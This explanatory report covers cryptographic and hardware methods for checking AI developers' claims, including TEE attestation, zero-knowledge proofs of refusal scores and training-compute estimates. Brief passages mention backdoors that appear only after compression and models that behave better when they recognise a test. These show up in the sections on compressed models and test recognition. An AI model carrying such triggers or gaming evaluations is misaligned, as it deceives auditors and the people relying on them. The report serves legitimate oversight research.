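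Regulators face the same difficulty. In December 2025, reports that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors led the European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general to act. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

### Signed model files

People who download a model can check it much as they would a signed document. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher hashes every file in the model, including the weights and configuration, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The publisher keeps the signature in a separate file, so the model's files stay unchanged. A user hashes the downloaded files,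 compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue's "Signed" badge is only a label on a web page, so to check a model, a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate. All three come from NVIDIA's service, so a cautious user should confirm the certificate's hash using a separate source.

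D could put the hash of M's manifest in its safety statement. Auditor A could then hash the files on D's premises and confirm that the statement describes them. The hospital cannot do this because D never sends it the weights. D could show A one set of files while serving the hospital from another.

D could also sign each of M's answers. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights, compression and deployment to each answer. The final signature would cover the hashes of the weights, the prompt and the answer. The proposal is one person's draft, not a standard, and expired on 2 October 2026. The signatures would make it hard for D to deny that it produced an answer. But if D's ordinary servers create the records, D can attach the hash of the tested weights to an answer from another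 model. Sharif's deployment record therefore has a field for a hardware attestation.

### How hardware attestation works

In a hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, so the hospital no longer has to take D's word for it. *Remote Attestation*, by the AI company Cohere, explains how this works in a service the company sells to businesses. The steps on machines with AMD processors are as follows.

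1. As the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads, including the firmware, the core of the operating system and the program that runs the model. These hashes are known as measurements.
2. A program inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The customer's software sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurements and the TEE's new public key, and the report also answers the random number, which shows that it is fresh. The signing key comes from the manufacturer and is built into the chip. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations, supplies its own signed evidence.
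4. The customer's software checks that the signatures trace back to AMD and NVIDIA, then compares the measurements with published values.
5. If everything matches, the customer's software encrypts its question with the TEE's public key. Only the TEE can decrypt it.

On machines with Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes. The hospital would then be relying on Intel both to make the chip and to check the evidence.

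The published values are informative only if someone has read the code behind them. Cohere says its code is open and reproducibly built, so anyone can rebuild the program from source and check whether the measurements match. If D kept its serving program secret, a match would show the hospital only that D was running the same unknown program as before.

Cohere's list of measured items also does not include the model's weights. Weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a program can load them after start-up. The hospital might therefore confirm which program is running without learning which model that program has loaded. To show which model is loaded, the measured program has to hash the weights itself and include the hash in a signed report.

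The same check can protect D's weights. D encrypts them before sending them to the machine and releases the decryption key only after the chip's report shows that the expected program is running. If someone has altered the program to copy the weights, its measurement will differ and D will withhold the key.

### Attestable Audits: prepare, audit and serve

Schnabl and colleagues combine these steps into three protocols that link a test to the answers users later receive. In each protocol, a TEE generates a key and publishes a hardware attestation of it, which the parties check before encrypting anything for the TEE.

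The optional prepare protocol makes a smaller version of the model. The developer sends the model to the trusted execution environment (TEE), which compresses it, hashes both versions and returns the smaller one. The TEE also publishes a signed record of both hashes, stating that the smaller model was made from the original.

In the audit protocol, the developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads its test program and prompts to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the prompts hidden from the developer. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops the model or the test program from interfering with the rest of the system. The TEE then releases one overall result, such as "485 of 500", and a signed record linking that result to the hashes of the model, test program and prompts. The record goes into a transparency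 log.

In the serve protocol, a TEE fetches the records from the log before loading the model, and stops if the model's hash does not match the one in the records. The hospital encrypts its question so that only this TEE can read it. It receives the answer with a signed record covering the model, the audit result, the question and the answer. If the model gives a dangerous reply, the hospital can later show a regulator that the tested model produced it.

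The hospital learns the score and the hashes but not the weights or the test prompts. One remaining risk to D is that a user can try to extract information about a model by asking it many questions.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), not GPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on three benchmarks of 500 prompts each, which covered answering multiple-choice questions, summarising and responding to toxic messages. Prices below are per 100,000 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

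| | Enclave | Plain CPU | GPU without a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Price | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's text gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of using a GPU, but that figure matches the plain CPU in the table ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled the CPU's price.

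This expense and delay are tolerable for a test but not for a public service. If M's 500 answers averaged 200 tokens, the test would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours. A user of the same system would wait almost two minutes for a 200-token answer, which the GPU could produce in about a second.

### Does testing a compressed model vouch for the full one?

The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues used quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. They argue that the prepare protocol lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that a test of the compressed one is a valid approximation.

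The signed record proves only that one model came from the other, and the results give mixed evidence on how similarly they behave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice questions, and the full model scored 58.9%. The true gap may be smaller, because the compressed model scored 57.4% when the researchers left out answers their software could not read, and because the two runs differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The two models gave almost the same number of toxic responses, 12 and 13 out of 500.

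The compressed and full models can have similar totals but fail on different prompts. For example, the compressed model might give a toxic response to 12 prompts that the full model handles well. The difference can also be deliberate. Sharif cites research in which attackers planted harmful behaviour that appeared only after compression, with a success rate of 88.7%. A refusal count for either version of M is therefore weak evidence about the other, and A should test the version that will serve the hospital.

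### TEEs with GPUs

Newer GPUs can run inside a TEE, which removes most of the prototype's overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead of such a system to be as low as fivefold, and the overheads measured in 2026 are far lower.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on one NVIDIA H100 with and without confidential computing and reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%. They divided each gap by the slower, protected speed. Measured against normal speed, the losses are about 15.0% and 17.5%. On the newer NVIDIA B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of only 1–3% with well-configured software. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on an NVIDIA H200 depends on how much work the GPU receives at a time.

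| Hardware and task | Cost of the protection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, models with 7 and 30 billion weights | 15.0% and 17.5% less output; 22% and 28% longer wait for the first token | Wang and colleagues |
| One H200 | High for short inputs and small batches, lower for large ones | *EnclaveX* |
| Four or eight B200s, model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight | Asad and Grunseid |
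| B200s with unmodified serving software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The B200 tests show why the figures vary so much. The protection barely affects calculations but slows communication, because the system encrypts data travelling between chips. With the protection on, sending one command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a simplified test program that sent about 181 commands for each token, each step took 2.41 times as long. When the program combined the commands into a single package, each step took only 4% longer.

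Both teams measured speed and did not check whether the protection would stop an attacker. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long hardware attestation or start-up took. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and the similar results they cite come from NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs.

Even so, A no longer has to shrink a large model to fit it into a TEE. The model with 229 billion weights was itself stored at 4 bits per weight, which saves memory and money. A can test a compressed model as long as it is the same compressed version that D serves.

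### Matching each answer to the tested model

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system for people who want to question a model about private data, such as patient notes, without revealing the data to one another. The system records most of what the hospital needs, although it was not built for audits. A program inside the TEE hashes the weights once at start-up. For each answer, it signs a record that links the weights, system prompt, input and output.

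In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, producing signed records for the answers added less than 0.2% to the running time. Having the chip attest once to a key that then signs the later records cut that added time by a factor of at least 13. Hashing each model took roughly a minute. At the same speed, hashing a model 100 times larger would take more than an hour and a half at start-up, though a machine could hash several parts at once.

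Suppose A's certificate listed the hashes below and the hospital compared them with the record attached to an answer in June.

| Component | A's certificate, April 2027 | Answer received in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| System prompt | a940… | 52bb… |
| Program that runs the model | 03df… | 03df… |

The weights are the ones A tested, but D has changed the system prompt. The hash does not show whether D corrected a spelling mistake or deleted an instruction to refuse hazardous requests. The hospital should treat the certificate as unconfirmed until A has read both versions. If D's misuse filter runs on another machine, outside the TEE, D could switch it off without changing any hash in the table. The certificate should therefore list the safeguards active during the test and mark those the hardware attestation covers.

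Even a harmless update breaks the match, which is a practical problem when updates are frequent. A could leave its test program and prompts in a TEE and rerun them after each update. But D would see every new score, and could keep adjusting M to raise the score without making M safer on other prompts. A should replace some of the prompts between runs, and the log should list every run so that readers can see how many versions failed before one passed.

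### Proving that a safeguard ran

A developer can also prove that it used a particular safeguard without revealing anything else about its system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. A guardrail is software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a TEE, which measures the guardrail at start-up, and then loads its private agent behind the guardrail. A user who wants proof receives a signed report containing the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the request and response.

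The researchers tried to cheat their own system 210 times by altering the guardrail's code, the signed report or the response, and the check detected every attempt. Responses took 25–38% longer with a TEE than without one, and creating each report took another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the TEE needed more memory.

In the experiments, Llama Guard 3, a model running on an outside service, judged whether content was safe. The signed report shows only that the measured program was set up to consult that service, not which model the service used. The agent's main model, GPT-5.1, also ran elsewhere.

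The guardrail, Llama Guard 3, also caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the guardrail's code must be public, a dishonest developer can look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety. For D's hospital customers, proof that the guardrail ran would be most useful alongside A's test results for M with the same guardrail switched on.

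### Checking without the developer's help

Hardware attestation works only if D agrees to it. Without D's help, the hospital can save M's answers to a set of its own questions, then repeat the questions each month and compare the answers. This is a simple form of behavioural fingerprinting. LLMmap, another fingerprinting method, can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using only eight questions, according to Ristea and Mavroudis.

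Telling two models apart is easier than noticing a small update to one of them. Answers can vary even when nothing important has changed, and the constantly shifting OpenAI labels suggest that a method has to tolerate a lot of this variation. A dishonest developer could also recognise the test questions and keep the answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend making test questions look like ordinary traffic by sending them from varied accounts and locations. If the answers clearly change, the hospital has good reason to question D, but unchanged answers do not prove that M is the same.

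| Method | What the outsider needs | Whom the outsider trusts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | The files themselves | The publisher | Does not show which model a remote service uses |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's report and published measurements | The chip makers, and whoever checked the code | Covers only what the TEE measures |
| Behavioural fingerprinting | Earlier answers to the same questions | Nobody, if the outsider runs the test | May miss small or concealed changes |

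A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the trust in chip makers with mathematics, but at a much higher computing cost.

### Trust in the chip and its owner

Anyone who relies on a hardware attestation trusts the manufacturer to build the chip correctly and guard its signing keys. For D's service, this would normally mean trusting NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. All three are American companies, and a foreign government might not accept relying on them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' TEEs, so that readers can choose which result to trust. But a flaw in any one TEE could expose D's weights or A's prompts.

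Researchers regularly find flaws in TEEs. The makers can fix many of them with updates, and the signed report shows which security version a machine is running, so the hospital's software can refuse an outdated one. Researchers with physical access to servers have also extracted secrets from several makers' TEEs, and Intel and AMD have responded that these products are not designed to resist such attacks. This matters because D may own the servers and could gain from a forged report. A should prefer to run the test in a data centre that D does not control, and should state in its certificate where the machines were.

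### Models that recognise a test

METR raised the concern about Claude Opus 4.6 that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A TEE does not remove this concern. If M recognises A's prompts as a test and behaves better, the chip will sign an accurate record of the score, but the score will be misleading.

A can remove some of the clues by sending its prompts through the same program and system prompt that serve the hospital. It can also write the prompts to resemble real requests, with the spelling mistakes and irrelevant detail typical of users. These steps make a test harder to recognise, but A cannot reliably confirm that M did not recognise it.

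### How much 485 refusals can show

Suppose that M behaves normally, all the hashes match and A marked every answer correctly. The result is still an estimate based on 500 prompts. If A drew them at random from a large pool of hazardous requests, another draw might have produced 480 refusals or 490. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the refusal rate across the whole pool:

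`(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

Here p is the observed rate, 0.97, and n is the number of prompts, 500. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The numerator is 0.9738 ± 0.0154 and the denominator is 1.0077, so the interval runs from about 95.1% to 98.2%.

M would therefore answer between 1.8% and 4.9% of the requests in the pool, or about 180 to 490 out of 10,000. If A used 2,000 prompts and M refused 1,940, the refusal rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 96.2% and 97.7%.

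The calculation does not apply to the 500 prompts in D's original statement, because D chose them itself. Even A's random draw covers only single attempts, and someone determined to get a dangerous answer will rephrase the question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. The hospital should check A's certificate for how many attempts A made with each prompt.

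## Proving a result without showing the model

A hardware attestation of Model M's refusal score requires the hospital to trust the companies that made the chips, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. Developer D publishes a commitment to M's weights, runs the test, and computes a file proving that the committed weights gave the reported score. Anyone can check the file on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

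South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this idea to many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that a reader can check without exchanging messages with whoever made it. It should have these properties:

- Completeness: if M refused 485 of the 500 prompts and D follows the procedure, D's proof passes the check.
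- Soundness: if M refused only 435, D cannot in practice produce a passing proof of 485.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what readers can infer from the score itself.

### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so D must first rewrite M in that form. South and colleagues' software, ezkl, converts each operation in a model into constraints, which are equations that the numbers in an honest run must satisfy. Suppose one step in M multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by the weights 3 and −2 and adds the results. D records the running totals, 12 and 2, and the constraints are 12 = 3 × 4 and 2 = 12 + (−2) × 5. For other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, D proves that each input and output appear together in a table of allowed pairs.

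Weights are usually fractions, which D multiplies by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.317 becomes 317 and an input of 2.4 becomes 2,400. Their product, 760,800, is now 1,000 times too large, so D divides by 1,000 and rounds to 761. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, express the rounded division of a by c, with result b, as follows:

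`2a + c = 2c × b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c`

Here 1,522,600 = 2,000 × 761 + 600, so r = 600, which is within the allowed range. If D claimed 762, r would have to be −1,400, which is outside that range.

D must prove the range as well as the equation. Proof systems keep only remainders after division by a large prime, much as D's toy signature kept remainders after division by 119. In that arithmetic, −1,400 is an ordinary, very large number, and the equation alone would accept it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the prime 2,130,706,433 and sets bounds for every step so that a developer cannot change the calculation and still satisfy the equations.

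Checking billions of equations one by one would take the hospital longer than running M, so D encodes the recorded numbers as polynomials and commits to them. The encoding ensures that the constraints hold only if two polynomials are identical, and the hospital's software compares the two at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree on at most 1,000 points, so with Solberg's prime a false claim would pass about once in 2.1 million attempts. Real systems draw the point from a far larger set of values. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2^−103, or about 1 in 10^31, for the whole proof. A hash of D's commitments determines the point, so D cannot choose a convenient one.

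Rounding also changes the model. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. One different token can change the rest of an answer. Overall scores may change much less. Two related models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Solberg did not measure refusals, so D should state that a proved score applies to the whole-number version of M.

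### Verification keys and trusted setup

Before D can prove anything, a setup step turns the constraints into a proving key for D and a verification key for everyone else. For a small language model, South and colleagues generated a proving key of 219 GB and a verification key of 4.2 kB.

A verification key, which is easy to confuse with D's public key, is used to check that someone carried out a particular calculation correctly. It doesn't identify who did the calculation, so D still has to sign the statement that accompanies the proof. D's public key is then used to check that D signed the statement, whether or not the statement is true.

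The hospital must also check that the verification key belongs to the right calculation. D could write constraints that add 50 to the number of refusals, and a valid proof of that calculation would pass with the matching key. Someone independent should therefore read the constraints, repeat the setup and sign the key's hash. In ezkl the setup uses the model's weights as well as its structure, so Auditor A may be the right party to do this.

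Some proof systems carry another risk because they rely on a trusted setup. They commit to a polynomial using its value at a point that nobody should know. Suppose that point is 4. The polynomials x² and 3x + 4 both equal 16 there, so anyone who knows the point can commit to one and later claim to have committed to the other. If D knew the point, it could forge a proof that M refused all 500 prompts, and readers could not tell it from an honest proof.

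To prevent this, many people each contribute a random value to the secret and then delete that value. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the results of a public ceremony that had more than 75 participants in 2023. The setup is secure if even one of them was honest. If D had run the setup alone, the hospital would again have to trust D.

Other systems need no trusted setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes one, and Solberg's system, which builds its commitments from hashes, is another. Hashes also suit proofs that people may consult in 2039, because a large quantum computer could calculate a trusted setup's secret point from the public setup file.

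### Proofs for small models in 2024

South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 19,800 weights. For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 weights, they needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token of its output. An image generator with four times as many weights took 142 seconds, because proving time depends mainly on how many operations a model performs. At nanoGPT's speed, proving 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take one machine almost nine years.

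Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also proved how a model was trained. In their system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its training data and proves each training step. An outsider can then ask a question about the data or the weights, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision. Each proof was about 9 kB, and checking it took 10 milliseconds.

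The price of a ZkAudit audit depended on what it checked. Checking whether an image classifier's training set resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108. Training a film recommender twice, to see how a change affected its recommendations, cost $8,456. ZkAudit reveals the model's structure but not its weights, and it cannot detect data that someone manipulated before the developer committed to it.

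### Proofs for large language models

By 2025, proving the output of a useful language model was possible but very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token for ZKTorch, a general-purpose system, on a model with 7 billion weights. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, and 86 a minute for Google's Gemma 3.

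On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens a second on one NVIDIA H100. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. According to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, although part of the difference may come from hardware.

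| | ezkl, 2024 | Sable, 2026 | FlashProve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | nanoGPT | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Weights | 250,000 | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them per token |
| Proving time per token | 2,781 seconds | 0.023 seconds | 0.009 seconds |
| Text covered by one proof | 1 token | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | 0.7 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 2.7 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
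| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Sable handles longer texts than FlashProve, up to 16,384 tokens, but Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and after about 20,000 proofs readers could recover them.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's structure. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, with texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and with a fixed rule for choosing each token instead of the random selection normally used in chatbots. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

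### The cost of proving Developer D's test

FlashProve's speed allows a rough estimate for D's 500 prompts. We assume that:

- M uses about as many weights per token as Llama 4 Maverick;
- each prompt and its answer fit within 1,024 tokens, and D pays for the full 1,024 every time;
- an H100 and its host computer cost $3 an hour.

D would have to prove 512,000 tokens (500 × 1,024). At 110 tokens a second, this would take about 78 minutes, and the one-time commitment to the weights would take another 39. In total, this would take just under two hours and cost about $6. The proofs would take up 9.4 GB, and checking them one after another would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

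If M used ten times as many weights per token, proving might take 13 hours and cost about $40. Long answers would cost more. At 398 seconds per 16,384-token answer, Sable would need about 55 hours to prove 500 such answers from a model with 32 billion weights.

This estimate leaves out several steps. D would first have to generate the answers with the whole-number version of M. It would also have to choose the FlashProve setting that checks every token of an answer, because the default checks only one. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers found no measurable difference in speed.

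The main omission is the marking. To check a FlashProve proof, a reader needs the prompt and the answer, and D cannot publish hazardous ones. The $6 therefore pays for proofs that D could show to Auditor A, who would count the refusals. To convince the public directly, D would also have to prove that a fixed marking program, run on the hidden prompts and answers, gives 485, while revealing only that number. South and colleagues describe this kind of summary proof, but nobody appears to have published one for a language model as large as Maverick. If the marking program were a large language model, D would have to prove its calculations too.

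### Range proofs and spot checks

D can already prove simpler claims with little computation. A range proof shows that a hidden number lies above or below a threshold. Suppose the hospital's contract requires M to refuse at least 95% of the prompts, or 475 of 500. A counts the refusals, commits to the total and signs the commitment. D can then use a range proof to show that the total is at least 475 without revealing the total itself.

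D subtracts 475 from 485, which leaves 10, and proves that five hidden binary digits, multiplied by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 respectively, add up to 10. The digits are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, because 10 = 8 + 2. For each digit b, D also proves that b × (b − 1) = 0, which is true only if b is 0 or 1. Five binary digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 31. If M had refused only 435 prompts, the difference would be −40, which no five digits could produce.

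Bulletproofs, a 2018 scheme that needs no trusted setup, can prove that a number fits within 64 bits using less than a kilobyte of data. D could use the same method for its operation count.

A range proof is only as reliable as the commitment behind it. If D had made the commitment itself and entered 485 after counting 435, the proof would still pass, so A should do the counting and signing. Proofs for several thresholds can also reveal the number. If one proof shows that the total is at least 485 and another shows that it is below 486, readers know that it is 485.

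Spot checks are another way to reduce computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only a sample of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, a full proof system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. But a sample can miss a small change, and each check reveals some of the weights, so the method would not suit D unless A did the checking.

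### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that M refused 485 prompts is no evidence that D chose the prompts well. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on one benchmark, prove the score and then honestly serve that same model. D could also test ten versions of M and publish only the best proof. To limit both problems, D should file its commitment to the weights in a transparency log before A draws the prompts at random.

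The proof also does not show that M is the model answering the hospital. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A company could report the results of a carefully trained version and then serve another that performs better in other ways. To rule this out, D would have to prove that M produced each answer, using the same commitment to the weights. With FlashProve, each proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text.

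The hospital would need fewer proofs if it saved M's answers and asked D to prove only a few, chosen at random. If D had used a cheaper model for 5% of the answers, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A valid proof shows that the tested weights can produce that answer, but not that D used them at the time.

Rounding makes such challenges unreliable today. Ticong reports that when Anthropic scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software, none matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. D could therefore fail a strict challenge even if it had served M honestly. A looser matching rule would avoid this but give the hospital less assurance.

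Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that proofs should cover the floating-point model that companies actually serve. Song's system checks a random sample of the calculation and allows for normal rounding errors. But with the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation without breaking the rules. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315. The fastest version took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not yet shown that this version hides everything it should. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, so others still need to test its claims.

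### Proofs compared with trusted execution environments

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment (TEE) |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospital trusts | The mathematics, the verification key and the checking software; in some systems, one honest setup participant | The chip makers, and whoever checked the code |
| Effect of D owning the machines | Cannot help D forge a score | May let D extract secrets or forge a report |
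| Who sees A's prompts | D, which has to run the test | Neither D nor the public |
| Version of M tested | Whole-number copy | Can be the version that D serves |
| Extra cost | 72 to 94 times the GPU time with FlashProve | Often less than a fifth on recent GPUs |

Proofs are most useful to readers who do not trust the hardware. A foreign government unwilling to rely on American chip makers could check a proof with software it wrote itself, running on its own computers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for occasional audits whose evidence people may want to recheck, and TEEs when the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

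Readers still have to trust software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and to write a slow verifier. The faster C++ verifier agreed with the slow one on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system. A mistake in the verifier could let a false score pass, while a mistake in the program that generates the proofs is more likely to harm D by leaking information about the weights.

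The third row of the table matters for repeated testing, because A needs new prompts once D has seen the old ones. D and A could avoid replacing the prompts by generating the proof inside a TEE, which would hide the prompts from D and the weights from A. A flaw in the chip might expose both sides' secrets, but it would not let anyone forge the score.

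## Checking a declaration of training compute

Developer D also declared that it used 1.7 × 10^26 operations for training. The proofs and hardware attestations of Model M's refusals provide no evidence about this figure. The count helps determine which laws apply to D, so a developer near a legal threshold has a reason to understate it.

California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. California's law also counts later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's original RAISE Act would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered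 smaller models made by distillation (training on a frontier model's answers). The amended act dropped both the cost test and the distillation rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above it, the EU AI Act presumes a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk. A developer can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that dozens of models would soon pass the threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

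### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two methods for estimating training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the time in use, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another.

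Suppose D trained M on 50,000 NVIDIA H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and D reports 40% utilisation.

`50,000 × 8,640,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26`

At 23% utilisation, the same chips would have performed 9.8 × 10^25 operations in that time, and M would fall below the state threshold. An outsider might learn the number of chips and the dates from news reports, but utilisation comes from training logs that developers rarely publish. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so D's 40% is plausible. If D claimed 20%, it would need to explain why, although breakdowns or poor software could reduce utilisation that much. D would find it much harder to dispute that M exceeds the EU threshold, because utilisation would have to be below about 2.3% for M to fall under it.

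D should also state which number format it used. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts operations equally regardless of precision. If D had trained M entirely in 8-bit format at 40% of that higher speed, the total would be 3.4 × 10^26.

The other method needs no information about chips. For some large language models, the European Commission (2025) approximates the total as:

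`6 × number of weights × number of training tokens`

For each token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more, so total training compute is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. If M has 1 trillion weights and D trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, the total is again 1.7 × 10^26 operations. Anyone can do this calculation when a developer publishes the number of weights and tokens. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reported.

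The formula is for dense models, which use every weight for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Llama 4 Maverick, the calculation should include only the weights active for each token. Counting all of Maverick's weights would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 24.

Auditor A could compare the two methods. If A calculated 1.7 × 10^26 from D's weights and tokens but found 20% utilisation in D's logs, A would know that at least one of D's records was wrong, or that D had used more chips or time than it declared.

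Even an honest estimate can be far from the true total. The Commission asks for a figure that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, with a record of its assumptions. With that margin, D's figure of 1.7 × 10^26 could mean a true total of about 1.2 to 2.2 × 10^26. A developer whose true total was 1.25 × 10^25 could report 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, and still be within the margin. The Illinois definition includes neither a method nor a margin of error.

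### What belongs in the total

Two honest developers could also get different totals by counting different things.

| Computing used for | EU guidelines | Illinois definition |
|---|---|---|
| The original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data, including discarded data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
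| Safety tests | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| A separate model that scores answers during training | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Not mentioned |

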